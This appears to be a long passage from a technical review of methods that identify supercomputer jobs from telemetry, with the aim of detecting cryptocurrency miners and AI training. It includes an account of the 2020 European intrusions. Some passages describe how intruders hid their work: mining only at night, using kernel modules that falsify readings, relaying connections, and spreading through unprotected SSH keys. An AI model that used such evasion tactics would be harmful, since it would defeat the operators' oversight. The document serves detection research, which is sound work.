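A classifier needs examples of miners to tell them from unfamiliar simulations. The team already had 16 inputs across the five mining programs, and Taxonomist's design makes it easy to add a class. A good test would train on four of the miners, hold out the fifth, and measure the false-positive rate on the 58,366 ordinary jobs, but the Taxonomist paper doesn't report one. At a rate of 0.1%, Volta's staff would have had about 58 false alarms in six months, few enough to investigate one by one.

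Other researchers have trained classifiers on the programs they wanted to find. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) reports over 90% accuracy for three programs on a cloud cluster: MCNP6 (radiation simulation), OpenFOAM (fluid simulation), and CADO-NFS (factoring large numbers). But each of these classes is a single program, while a miner class has to cover many programs.

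In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (HPC here means hardware performance counters), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on the mining algorithms themselves so that it wouldn't be tied to one currency. They covered every currency that the ten largest mining pools were mining. This is a reasonable way to define a class, because mining consists of a few algorithms repeated endlessly.

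The measurements still have to cover the hardware the program runs on. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection* describes a detector with 96% accuracy that failed when the attacker moved the mining from the CPU to a GPU. Taxonomist's 721 metrics would also miss GPU activity on a machine with GPUs.

A class defined by purpose is much harder to learn. In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs and got F-scores between 14% and 85%. They concluded that counters and machine learning cannot reliably separate the two, because the same low-level events can serve good or bad purposes. Manuel Egele, who helped develop Taxonomist, was also on this team.

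In this respect, AI training is more like cryptocurrency mining than malware, because it is a type of calculation rather than something defined by its author's intent. But training is far more varied than mining, and some simulations also use matrix multiplication.

### One metric and two minutes

Taxonomist labels a job only after it has finished, which is too late to stop a cryptocurrency miner. Ates and colleagues suggested that the first few minutes might be enough, but they didn't test this. Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) tested it with a much simpler method in *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*. They took the idea from Shazam, a phone app that names a song by looking up a short recording in a table.

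The dictionary uses one metric at a time. For each node in a training run, it takes the average reading between 60 and 120 seconds after the start and rounds it. Rounding to two digits turns 1,358 into 1,400, for example, so that small fluctuations don't matter. The metric's name, the node's position in the job, the time window and the rounded average together form a fingerprint, which the dictionary stores next to the program and input that produced it. These are some of the stored averages for a metric called nr_mapped:

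| Program | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| MG | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| BT and SP | 7,600 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,100 |
| miniGhost | 7,900 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| LU | 8,400 | 8,300 | 8,300 | 8,300 |

Two minutes after a new job starts, the system computes a fingerprint for each node, looks them up, and returns the program with the most matches. It labels a job that averages about 6,000 on all four nodes as FT. If nothing matches, it labels the job unknown, so the method needs no confidence threshold. BT and SP have the same fingerprint here too, so the system returns both names. Rounding to three digits separates them, but finer rounding also makes ordinary noise more likely to prevent a match.

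With this one metric, the dictionary reached F-scores above 95%, close to Taxonomist's results with 721 metrics and the whole run. Jakobsche and colleagues reused the Taxonomist data, with the same programs, machine and compilers, so this is not independent confirmation. They worked with the public version, which has a third of the runs and 562 of the metrics.

Their result helps explain Taxonomist's perfect score. At least thirteen metrics, each used alone, scored 0.95 or higher in cross-validation. The public data contain 30 four-node runs of each combination of program and input, so in a five-fold split, a test run has about 24 near copies in the training data. With so many copies and only eleven programs, almost any steady measurement is enough to identify the program.

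The Linux metric nr_mapped counts the pages of memory that hold mapped files, such as the program's own code and the libraries it loads, so it may depend more on how someone built the program than on what it computes. That would explain why FT has the same fingerprint for all three inputs, and it would mean that a new compiler or library version could change the fingerprint. An AI training job might stand out because its libraries are so large, but so might a job that only runs a trained model.

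Jakobsche and colleagues also ran two stricter tests that Ates and colleagues had not. One used only inputs that were missing from training, and the other used only programs that were missing from training. They write that both results leave room for improvement. One cause is that some programs' fingerprints change with the input. The grid code miniAMR averaged 7,800, 8,000 and 10,000 to 11,000 for its three inputs. The team also doubts that fingerprints would stay unique in a larger collection of programs.

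Two members of the team later classified applications by their executable files instead of their resource use. In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) argue that classification by resource use can be unreliable when the machine is noisy or the input is new. They compared fuzzy hashes of 5,333 executable files from 92 applications and kept 19 of those applications out of training. Their average F-score was 90%, with "unknown" counted as the correct answer for the 19. Jakobsche and colleagues repeat the warning about resource use in *SIREN*.

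ClusterCockpit's *XGBoost Multi-Label Classification API* (2025) uses telemetry to sort jobs into about 60 application classes, including VASP, compared with Taxonomist's eleven. It gives a confidence for each label. Its inputs are roofline metrics, which compare how fast a job calculates with how fast it moves data to and from memory.

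## Naming jobs on production machines: XDMoD, Mira and Cori

Ates and colleagues started their training jobs themselves, so they knew which program each one ran. On a production machine, users start the jobs, and the center has to work out from its records which program each job ran.

Three studies trained classifiers on the jobs of ordinary users. Gallo, White and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, used jobs from Stampede, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility*, used jobs from Mira at Argonne National Laboratory. Li, Cook and Chen (2023), in *ARcode*, used jobs from Cori, Perlmutter's predecessor at NERSC. A fourth study, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance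 Computing*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tried three programs on the laboratory's own cloud. None of the four had a class for AI training.

| Machine and study | Classes | Source of the labels | Training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stampede, Gallo and colleagues | 20 applications | Path of the program file | 100,000 jobs for each | 97% |
| Mira, Liu and colleagues | 20 programs and "other" | Name of the program file | Random 70/30 split of 127,585 runs | 99.5% |
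| Cori, Li and colleagues | 12 applications | Names in job scripts, unclear ones removed | 60% training, 20% tuning, 20% test, from 23,665 jobs | 89.7% |
| Laboratory cloud, Longoni and colleagues | 3 programs | The team ran the programs | Separate runs of the same three problems | Over 90% |

### Stampede: the jobs without a name

XDMoD is a tool that the University at Buffalo built for the National Science Foundation to track how researchers use its supercomputers. An extension called SUPReMM joins three records of each job. The accounting record gives the user, the size and the run time. Lariat, which XALT later replaced, gives the path of the program file. TACC_Stats reads each node's counters when the job starts, when it ends and every ten minutes in between. SUPReMM averages each metric over the job and all its nodes, and calculates how much the nodes differ.

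Gallo and colleagues checked the program paths of all 1,683,850 jobs that ran for more than a minute on Stampede in 2014 against a list of 121 widely used applications. They could name the application in 58% of the jobs. Another 14% ran files with names like "a.out" or "main", which matched nothing on the list. Lariat had no record of the other 28%, mostly because users had not started their programs with the center's own launch command.

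The team then trained a support vector machine, a method that looks for boundaries between classes, on named jobs, and it did well on other named jobs, as the table shows. VASP and the molecular simulator NAMD made up half of these jobs, and many of the errors were other programs' jobs labeled as one of these two. The published error counts imply that the classifier recognized about 77% of Python jobs, which is below its average, and labeled nearly half of the rest as VASP. Some of these Python jobs may have trained neural networks, but the label doesn't show whether they did.

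Gallo and colleagues also ran the classifier on 714,209 jobs that had no name. When they required a confidence of about 80%, it could name at most about a fifth of them. It could name more than 85% of jobs from known applications, even at a required confidence of 90%. The team concluded that most of the unnamed jobs ran custom programs that were not on the classifier's list. Nobody knows how many of the assigned names were right, because there were no labels to check them against.

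Gallo and colleagues next tried twelve broad categories, such as astrophysics, fluid dynamics and molecular dynamics. The classifier again got 97% of the known jobs right, though only 66% of the Python jobs. It could place hardly any more of the unnamed jobs than before. This matters for detecting AI training, which is also a broad category. Every application in the 97% test was also in the training data, and the classifier rarely gave a confident answer for programs outside that list.

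Five metrics were enough for 90% accuracy: memory in use, how much memory use varied between nodes, clock ticks per instruction, clock ticks per read from the processor's fastest cache, and the share of processor time spent in the operating system. Network traffic added very little. But in *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers*, Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas (2023) found that network metrics separated jobs best at a center in Galicia, Spain. They grouped similar jobs without labels, so they measured how distinct the groups were, not whether each group was one program. Gallo and colleagues warn that a metric can look unimportant because another carries the same information.

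They report limited success in a first attempt at classifiers that work on more than one machine. Features that described how a metric changed over time transferred better than averages did. They add that such a classifier is useful only if the machines run similar applications.

### Mira: 99.5% on a random split

Mira was an IBM machine with 49,152 nodes, which Argonne retired at the end of 2019. Liu and colleagues combined logs from its scheduler, its control system and its hardware with Darshan's file records and the output of Autoperf, a library that records MPI calls and processor counters. They described each run of a program by seven numbers:

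- the share of time spent in MPI communication
- the share of time spent on file access through MPI
- operations per second
- floating-point operations per second
- processes per node
- memory reads per clock cycle
- memory writes per clock cycle

The labels were the names of the 20 most common program files of 2018, which covered 94.9% of the runs, plus "other" for the rest. The team used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

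The random split probably inflated the 99.5% accuracy considerably. An average job on Mira contained six to ten program runs, and Liu and colleagues assigned individual runs, rather than whole jobs, to the training and test sets. Many test runs must therefore have had other runs from the same job in the training data. The features may also partly identify the user. When the team plotted the runs so that similar ones lay close together, the clusters matched user names as well as program names, and users choose one of the seven features, the number of processes per node. Testing on users absent from the training data would have shown how much this raised the accuracy.

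*Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with twelve hardware counters in place of the seven features. Accuracy was 99.1%, precision 96.7% and recall 96.3%. If precision and recall are averages over the classes, the classifier did worse on the less common programs, because average recall would equal accuracy if all classes were the same size. The paper also found that the 30 most active users accounted for about 65% of Mira's machine time, so a test job usually resembled many earlier ones.

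Both teams suggest using the method to check whether people use the machine for the work they proposed. Autoperf's coverage is a serious obstacle, because it recorded only about 22% of the program runs on Mira between 2016 and 2019. It misses programs that don't use MPI or that stop before closing MPI properly, and users can switch it off, which someone misusing the machine has an obvious reason to do. Lewis and colleagues point out that a center can read the hardware counters without Autoperf, which would make the monitoring harder to avoid, although their own data came from Autoperf.

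### Cori: telemetry as a picture

In the 2021 poster *Detecting and Identifying Applications by Job Signatures in HPC Systems*, Li, Cook and Chen started with a method close to Taxonomist's. They used three metrics from more than 18,000 jobs run on Cori over two months: node power, instructions per clock cycle and memory in use. They fed nine statistics of each metric into a random forest. It did best on the weather model WRF and worst on the chemistry code NWChem, and the team conceded that the results were not always good for certain applications.

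Such statistics discard the order of events. *ARcode* keeps it by turning the same three metrics into a picture:

1. It shortens or stretches each recording to 128 points. For a 48-hour job, each point averages more than 22 minutes.
2. It rescales the points so that the lowest reading becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1.
3. It converts each value into the angle that has this value as its cosine.
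4. For every pair of points, it adds the two angles and takes the cosine of the sum. The results fill a grid of 128 by 128 pixels.
5. It combines the grids for power, instructions and memory as the red, green and blue of one color picture.

Suppose a job's power ranges from 100 to 300 watts. A reading of 300 becomes 1, with an angle of 0°, and a reading of 200 becomes 0, with an angle of 90°. The pixel for this pair is the cosine of 90°, which is 0. A convolutional neural network, a model designed for images, then learns which patterns belong to which application, so nobody has to choose the statistics by hand.

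The picture method was 89.67% accurate, compared with 93.81% for a random forest that used statistics of the same three metrics. The rescaling in step 2 may be one reason, because it removes differences in level that the forest can use. For example, a job that varies between 100 and 300 watts gives the same picture as one that varies between 200 and 400 watts if their curves have the same shape.

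Li and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in which an answer counts only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. *ARcode* was the most accurate method at every threshold above 0.4, by as much as 18.87% at the strictest one. But confidence means different things in the two methods. In a random forest it reflects the share of trees that agree, which is seldom all of them, while a neural network's confidence is often near 1 even when its answer is wrong. It would be fairer to set each method's threshold so that both label the same share of jobs, and then count the errors.

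Accuracy fell sharply when the network was given only the beginning of a job. With the first quarter of the recording, it recognized 77% of WRF jobs but only 17% of CP2K jobs and 13% of Quantum Espresso jobs, both materials codes. Random guessing among the twelve classes would be right about 8% of the time. For NWChem, accuracy was only 47% even with the first three quarters of the recording, compared with 90% for the full recording. A likely cause is that *ARcode* stretches a partial recording to fill the whole picture, so events appear in different places than they did in training. The fingerprint dictionary of Jakobsche and colleagues worked with two minutes of data, but it was tested on benchmarks rather than users' jobs.

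The team tested unseen applications by removing one application from training and counting "unknown" as the right answer for it. The random forest scored higher at thresholds below 0.8, and *ARcode* scored higher above that. As in the Taxonomist study, the test still included the other applications, so the score mostly reflects performance on those.

All twelve applications are scientific codes for fields such as chemistry, climate and particle physics, and none trains neural networks. The team left out one of Cori's two processor types because the same program can produce very different readings on different hardware. Neither Cori study used GPU counters, which NERSC now collects on Perlmutter.

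### Billing meters and sensitive programs

The cloud study, by Gianluca Longoni and colleagues, is an early attempt to recognize programs that might interest a security agency. The team tested the radiation code MCNP6, a standard tool in nuclear design; CADO-NFS, which factors integers, a problem whose difficulty protects some encryption keys; and the fluid code OpenFOAM. They used ten meters of processor, memory, disk and network use that cloud software can keep for billing, so a provider could apply the method without looking inside a customer's virtual machines. However, they sampled the meters every five seconds, while billing systems usually take readings tens of minutes apart.

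Each program solved a single problem on two small virtual machines, and the test data came from new runs of the same problem. CADO-NFS left one of the two machines nearly idle, which gave the classifiers a clue unrelated to factoring. Even so, a decision tree, one of the two methods Longoni and colleagues rated best, labeled 29% of the CADO-NFS readings as OpenFOAM. A support vector machine recognized only half of the OpenFOAM readings.

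The MCNP6 problem concerned radiation from a source inside a beryllium sphere. The team left criticality problems (whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself) for future work. A nuclear inspector would probably care more about those, but recognizing that a job runs MCNP6 is not enough to tell which kind of problem it is solving.

### Wrong labels and changing machines

On Cori, Li and colleagues found that 42.4% of the application names taken from job scripts were inaccurate, many of them names like "test" or "b.sh". They therefore kept only jobs with accurate names, which made the labels more reliable but left *ARcode* untested on the rest. On Stampede, the jobs without a recognizable name were very different from the others. *ARcode* may likewise do worse on badly named jobs, which are the ones a center most needs to identify.

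A label can also be correct but uninformative. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) could attach an application name to only about 39% of the computing time it studied, and those names included Python and charm++, a programming system that NAMD and other codes are built on.

Gallo and colleagues ran into a related problem when trying to predict which jobs had failed. They used each job's exit code as the label, but that code usually comes from the last command in the user's script, so a successful simulation counts as a failure if the script then fails to delete a temporary file. The classifiers fitted the training jobs very well but did poorly on new ones.

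Even with good labels, a classifier can become less accurate as the machine changes. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), which describes a system for finding faults from telemetry, notes that maintenance, new firmware, changes in cooling and a different mix of jobs can shift a cluster's normal readings. It therefore computes averages and trends separately for each period between such changes. If new firmware raised every power reading by 20 watts, a random forest trained on average power might start to mislabel jobs. *ARcode*'s rescaling would remove this constant shift, but not a change in the shape of the curve, which a new version of a program could cause. None of the four studies reports training a classifier before such a change and testing it afterwards.

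Splitting the jobs by date would be a simple first check. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) does this in all its experiments, which predict how long jobs will run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and the American supercomputer Eagle. Users ran an average of about 7,000 jobs each on Fugaku and 11,000 on Eagle, so a random split would put many nearly identical jobs in both the training and test sets. Lewis and colleagues also split by date when they predicted run times on Mira, but not when they identified programs.

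Researchers at Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, are trying to rely less on labels. In *Decode the Workload* (2025), they train autoencoders on processor metrics. These neural networks compress a recording of the metrics into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Jobs of the same type should get similar numbers, though a person still has to identify each type. Faster sampling made the types easier to tell apart. The team calls the work preliminary.

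Everyday practice is well behind this research. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) calls machine learning on job recordings "feasible but challenging" because jobs differ so much in length and size. Staff at many of the participating centers still search the job data themselves for faulty jobs.

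## The 2020 intrusions at European supercomputers and the detection of miners

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe, and many centers cut their machines off from the internet. The technology site ZDNet headlined its story *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. Taxonomist's builders had wanted to catch this kind of misuse. In their own accounts, the centers were much less certain that the intruders wanted to mine, and none reported that job telemetry had revealed the intrusion.

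### The shutdowns

ARCHER, at the University of Edinburgh, was the UK's main academic supercomputer, with 118,080 processor cores. On 11 May its staff closed it to users because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes, the computers where users prepare and submit jobs. Jobs already running or waiting would continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020).

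*ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) gives the operator's account of the incident, which lasted until 21 May. Staff replaced all passwords and login keys, restored local file systems to their earlier state and scanned the others for compromised files. Users then had to set new passwords and upload new keys, and self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

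In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, bwHPC's *IT security incident* notice listed five systems as unavailable: bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* adds machines at Jülich, Dresden and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, as well as the Swiss national center. Some of these outages lasted much longer than ARCHER's. Karlsruhe's two machines, bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II, only came back in mid-June, according to Buchmüller and Raffeiner's *IT Security Incident* (2020).

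The intruders moved from center to center with stolen credentials for SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. An SSH user can log in without a password by keeping a private key on one computer and putting the matching public key on the other. A passphrase should protect the private key, but SSH accepts an empty passphrase. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, so an intruder who got into one account could find an unprotected key and the addresses where it might work. The administrators of those machines have only the public key, so they can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase.

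### Twelve days at Bath

James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, led the response at the University of Bath, whose supercomputer Balena had about 3,000 cores and 400 users. His slides, *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), give an unusually detailed timeline.

Late on 11 May, Balena's manager forwarded the system administrator an e-mail about "issues with ARCHER". The next day, a mailing list for supercomputing staff warned of what looked like a coordinated attack on UK centers. By late afternoon, the Bath team knew that one account gave onward access to Balena. The administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access (full control of the machine), but Davenport authorized a block on outgoing connections as a precaution.

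On the morning of 13 May, Davenport found that the mail system was marking the team's messages about the incident as spam. At 2:40 that afternoon, the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline within the hour.

Just before midnight, another center sent the team a description of two hidden files. One, called .fonts, gave root access to whoever ran it. The other, .low, was probably a tool for altering log files. The center included checksums of both files but warned that the intruders might have compiled them separately on each machine, which would change the checksums. Davenport told his team to ignore the checksums and search for the name, because nobody had a legitimate reason to keep a file called .fonts with root privileges.

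Balena reopened on 22 May, although the team still didn't know how the intruders had gained root access. Davenport writes that the method is still unknown in 2026, at least from unclassified information. The team treated 3 to 15 May as the period of the attack, so the intruders may have been active for eight days before the first e-mail arrived.

### One campaign or two

The European Grid Infrastructure (EGI) is a federation of academic data centers with its own security team, EGI CSIRT. On 15 May the team published an advisory about two incidents. In the first, intruders used academic machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) explains that the second involved the loader and log cleaner that other centers knew as .fonts and .low.

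EGI CSIRT wrote in its advisory that the incidents "may or may not be correlated", a passage that SecurityWeek quotes. But Infosecurity Magazine reported mining as the purpose of both, and The Cyber Post wrote that both appeared to be the work of the same actor. Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* distinguished one cluster of attacks that installed mining software from another that installed only a backdoor.

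Some evidence suggests that the two incidents were connected. Cado Security notes that both included logins from the same hacked computer in Kraków. The server that coordinated the mining also appeared to share a security certificate with a machine in China that Cado links to both incidents. This suggests shared equipment and perhaps a single group, but two groups can also use the same hacked computer.

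Statements from the victims fit Duo's account better. The University of Edinburgh called reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining "incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the center's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, described mining as an unproven hypothesis. Davenport suspected that mining might be camouflage. In a statement of 20 May, EGI (2020) mentioned mining malware only "in some instances". The intrusions at ARCHER and Balena are therefore good evidence of how stolen logins spread, but not of how well a center would detect mining.

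### How the centers found out

ARCHER's operators learned of the intrusion from the machine's supplier, Cray/HPE. According to Simpson and colleagues, the company recognized traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about. Davenport writes that Jülich warned Cray's German office, which warned the UK office, which then warned ARCHER.

Other centers searched their systems once they knew what to look for. The computing center in Kaiserslautern (RHRK) found signs of the attack on its cluster Elwetritsch. Its *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020) asked other administrators to check for the hidden files .fonts and .catalog. GWDG's *Information* page reports that Göttingen searched its machines and found no traces. Log files were less reliable evidence because the intruders had a tool for removing their own entries.

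Kranzlmüller told LRZ's interviewer that his staff would notice immediately if power use suddenly rose. He was explaining why he doubted the mining theory, not how the center had found the intruders. He dated the first hacks to the beginning of the year, months before the shutdown. An intruder who only installs a backdoor uses almost no power, so telemetry would record very little. Mining might not raise total power use much either if it replaces a job that would have used the same nodes.

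In at least one case, the intruders set their mining software to run only at night to avoid detection, according to EGI CSIRT's advisory, as quoted by Duo. This would help against staff who check the machine during working hours, but much less against LDMS, which records day and night. Night-time activity is normal on a supercomputer, and Simpson and colleagues put ARCHER's average utilization that quarter at 82%. A busy processor on a node where the scheduler had placed no job would be more suspicious.

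The intruders also hid their activity with a malicious module in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. LDMS gets much of its data from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the kernel could falsify those readings. Measurements taken outside the node, such as those from a power meter, would be harder to falsify.

### Authorized users who mined

Some miners already have an account. In its March 2014 report to Congress, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who had mined bitcoins on supercomputers at two universities. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing time to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000, but someone else was paying for the electricity and the machines.

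In February 2018, Russia's nuclear research center in Sarov confirmed that staff had tried to use its computers for mining. Russian press reports said the center's security department noticed when the staff connected a supercomputer to the internet.

Authorized users don't need stolen keys or hidden files, so the searches that worked in 2020 would not find them. A center would have to look at what their jobs do. Telemetry could help with that, and also when an intruder submits a job through a stolen account. Peisert's original question, whether a job resembles the user's earlier ones, applies in both cases.

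### Why mining is easier to recognize than AI training

Each cryptocurrency specifies the scrambling function that miners must compute, and its network rejects answers produced with any other. Miners can rewrite the surrounding program, but they cannot change this function, which takes up nearly all the running time.

AI developers can vary their computations far more than miners can. They can change the model, the arithmetic precision, the number of examples per batch or the way they divide the work among GPUs, and still produce a trained model. A detector that has learned to recognize one kind of training may therefore miss another.

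Mining also repeats so quickly that a few seconds of measurements contain many complete guesses and look much like any other few seconds of the same job. The large training job described earlier took ten seconds per step, so a five-second sample would not cover a full step. Training also pauses to save checkpoints or test the model, whereas a miner running at full speed rarely needs to pause.

Mining nodes hardly need to communicate, because each can try different guesses independently. Training on a single GPU also produces little traffic between nodes, so low traffic alone doesn't identify a miner.

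A more useful clue is that miners have to connect to machines outside the center to get paid. Most join a pool, a group that divides the guessing and the rewards among its members, and each machine must receive work from the pool's server and return its results. EGI CSIRT could therefore publish the address of the server used in the 2020 mining incident. The intruders had tried to obscure such connections by relaying them through other hacked machines. An AI training job can read its data and save the finished model within the center, so it may make no outside connections.

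A currency's developers can agree to replace the function its miners compute. Monero switched from CryptoNight to RandomX in late 2019, a few months before the European intrusions. RandomX makes the processor run small, randomly generated programs, so its pattern is more varied than that of a single repeated formula. A detector trained on CryptoNight would have needed examples of RandomX.

### A detector trained on two laptops

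Gangwal and colleagues tested their detector of mining functions on two ordinary laptops with different Intel processors, not on a supercomputer.

They chose miners for eleven currencies, each with a different function, and eleven other tasks, including a Skype call, a Netflix film, a video game and NAMD, the molecular simulator that was common on Stampede. Of the other tasks, only NAMD appears among the supercomputer applications in the earlier studies. One ran a random forest, but none trained a neural network.

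For each of the 22 programs, the team made 50 recordings on each laptop:

1. It restarted the laptop and ran one program until its behavior was stable.
2. It counted 28 kinds of event, such as cache misses and mispredicted branches, ten times a second for 30 seconds.
3. It reduced each kind of event to twelve statistics, which gave 336 numbers per recording.
4. It trained a classifier on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the other 10%, then repeated this with nine more random splits.

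A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings worked almost as well. The classifier also identified the currency being mined, with about 98.7% accuracy on the first laptop and 98.6% on the second.

These random splits put recordings of the same program in both training and testing, as in Taxonomist's easiest test. Gangwal and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with three Bitcoin miners, training the detector on one and testing it on another. Accuracy was still about 99.7% or higher. The test also included all the familiar programs, so overall accuracy could be high despite some mistakes on the new miner. But even if every error fell on the new miner, the detector would have recognized about 93% of that miner's recordings, assuming all 22 programs made up equal shares of the test.

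This is much better evidence of a general mining class than Taxonomist's test, which labeled both miners and ordinary jobs "unknown". But all three programs computed the same Bitcoin function, and the team did not test a function that was missing from the training data. They argued that a new currency's function becomes public before people can mine it, which leaves time to collect examples and retrain.

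The detector's signatures learned on one laptop were useful on another with the same processor, but not on one with a different processor. This may be manageable within a supercomputer, where thousands of nodes are often identical, but each new supercomputer would need its own training data. The team measured individual processes, while LDMS usually records whole nodes. The team also tested only miners that run on CPUs and left detecting GPU miners for future work.

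A miner could also avoid detection by working more slowly or running other calculations at the same time. Gangwal and colleagues assume that miners won't do this because they want the highest possible profit. But the night-time miners of 2020 accepted a lower profit to stay hidden, although their schedule would not defeat this detector if it kept running overnight.

The false-positive rate is the main uncertainty for a supercomputing center. The team had only 550 recordings of ordinary tasks on each laptop. Even with no false alarms among 550 independent recordings, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, the 1.68 million jobs that ran on Stampede in 2014 would have produced about 8,400 false alarms, or 23 a day. The actual rate might be far lower, or it might be higher because supercomputer jobs differ so much from films and video calls. A center could measure it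 by running the detector on several months of its users' jobs and checking every alarm.

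## Labeled GPU traces: MIT SuperCloud, Philly and Helios

None of the classifiers described so far learned from jobs labeled as AI training. In 2021 and 2022, a team from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory published records of thousands of such jobs, with GPU readings taken about ten times a second. Microsoft, the Chinese company SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory have also released records from clusters used almost entirely for AI. But no job in these collections is labeled as a simulation, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector would mistake a simulation for AI training.

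### The MIT SuperCloud data

The MIT records come from TX-Gaia, a cluster with 480 nodes without GPUs and 224 nodes with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) describe the collection method in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*. An NVIDIA tool reads every GPU assigned to a job every 100 milliseconds, a hundred times as often as on Perlmutter, and Slurm records processor and file activity every ten seconds. Each node writes the readings to its own disk and copies them to central storage when the job ends.

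The full collection takes up more than 2 terabytes. Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, count over two million traces from about nine months. Most GPU jobs (85%) used a single GPU, and the median job ran for about four minutes. But according to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), jobs longer than a day account for 70% of the GPU-hours.

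To protect users' privacy, the team removed job names and working directories and replaced user and job numbers with codes, so outsiders can't label the jobs by name the way researchers did on Stampede, Mira and Cori. Samsi and colleagues suggested several questions for others to study, including whether workloads can be identified as "AI/ML jobs vs. other kinds of compute". The full collection probably contains both kinds, but the public data doesn't show which jobs are which.

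The labeled jobs are a small, separate part of the dataset. The MIT team created them by running well-known neural networks itself, so the counts for each network only show what the team chose to run. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) mistakenly presents these counts as the makeup of the cluster's workload and concludes that image models dominate.

### Naming the neural network

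*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) invited researchers to identify the neural network in each labeled job from its GPU readings. The contest is part of a joint program of MIT and the US Air Force. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) lists the contest's aims as saving energy, improving scheduling and finding jobs that break a center's rules.

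The 3,430 labeled jobs fall into 26 classes. Twenty are image models: nine versions of U-Net, six of ResNet, three of VGG and two of Inception. Two are language models, BERT and DistilBERT, and four are graph networks, which work on data such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. U-Net accounts for 42% of the jobs.

For each GPU in a job, the team cut out about 60 seconds of data, or 540 readings from each of seven sensors:

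- GPU utilization
- memory utilization
- free memory
- used memory
- GPU temperature
- memory temperature
- power

These seven measurements are partly redundant. Free and used memory add up to the GPU's total, and Samsi and colleagues found that power, utilization and temperature rise and fall together across jobs. The sensors also don't measure arithmetic precision, tensor-core activity or traffic between GPUs, which are among the most likely to differ between training and simulation.

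The team made one set of windows from the start of each run, one from the middle and five from random points. It used 80% of each set for training and 20% for testing. Tang and colleagues report about 2 gigabytes of labeled data, while *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports 65. The smaller figure may refer to the one-minute windows, which would take up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bytes per reading.

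The best baseline was a random forest that used covariances, which measure how two sensors vary together:

1. It rescales the sensors so that their readings are comparable.
2. For each pair of sensors, it multiplies their readings at each moment and adds up the 540 products.
3. It does the same for each sensor paired with itself. Seven sensors give 21 pairs and 7 such squares, so 28 numbers replace 3,780 readings.
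4. The forest learns which values of these 28 numbers belong to which network.

Suppose rescaled utilization is −1, 0 and 1 at three successive moments. The sum of its products with rescaled power is 2 if power is also −1, 0 and 1, and −2 if power is 1, 0 and −1. Reordering the three moments doesn't change the sum, so the method doesn't use the order of events.

A true covariance subtracts each sensor's average over the window first, but the paper's formula omits this step. If the team rescaled the sensors using averages over all the training jobs, as is common, the 28 numbers also reflect how high each sensor's readings were. The forest could then identify a network partly by its typical power draw.

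| Method | Start of run | Middle of run | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, covariances | 81.80% | 93.02% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, principal components | 83.17% | 89.76% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine, covariances | 67.24% | 73.21% | 70.6–71.7% |
| Support vector machine, principal components | 82.13% | 80.84% | 75.3–76.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 82.57% | 92.09% | 90.8% |

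Principal components are weighted combinations of the readings that preserve as much of their variation as possible. The recurrent network processes the 540 moments in order, so it could in principle learn the rhythm of the training steps. The team reported its best accuracy at any point during training, which makes its scores somewhat favorable. Yet it did no better than the forest, which suggests that rhythm added little information beyond the sensors' levels and how their readings varied together.
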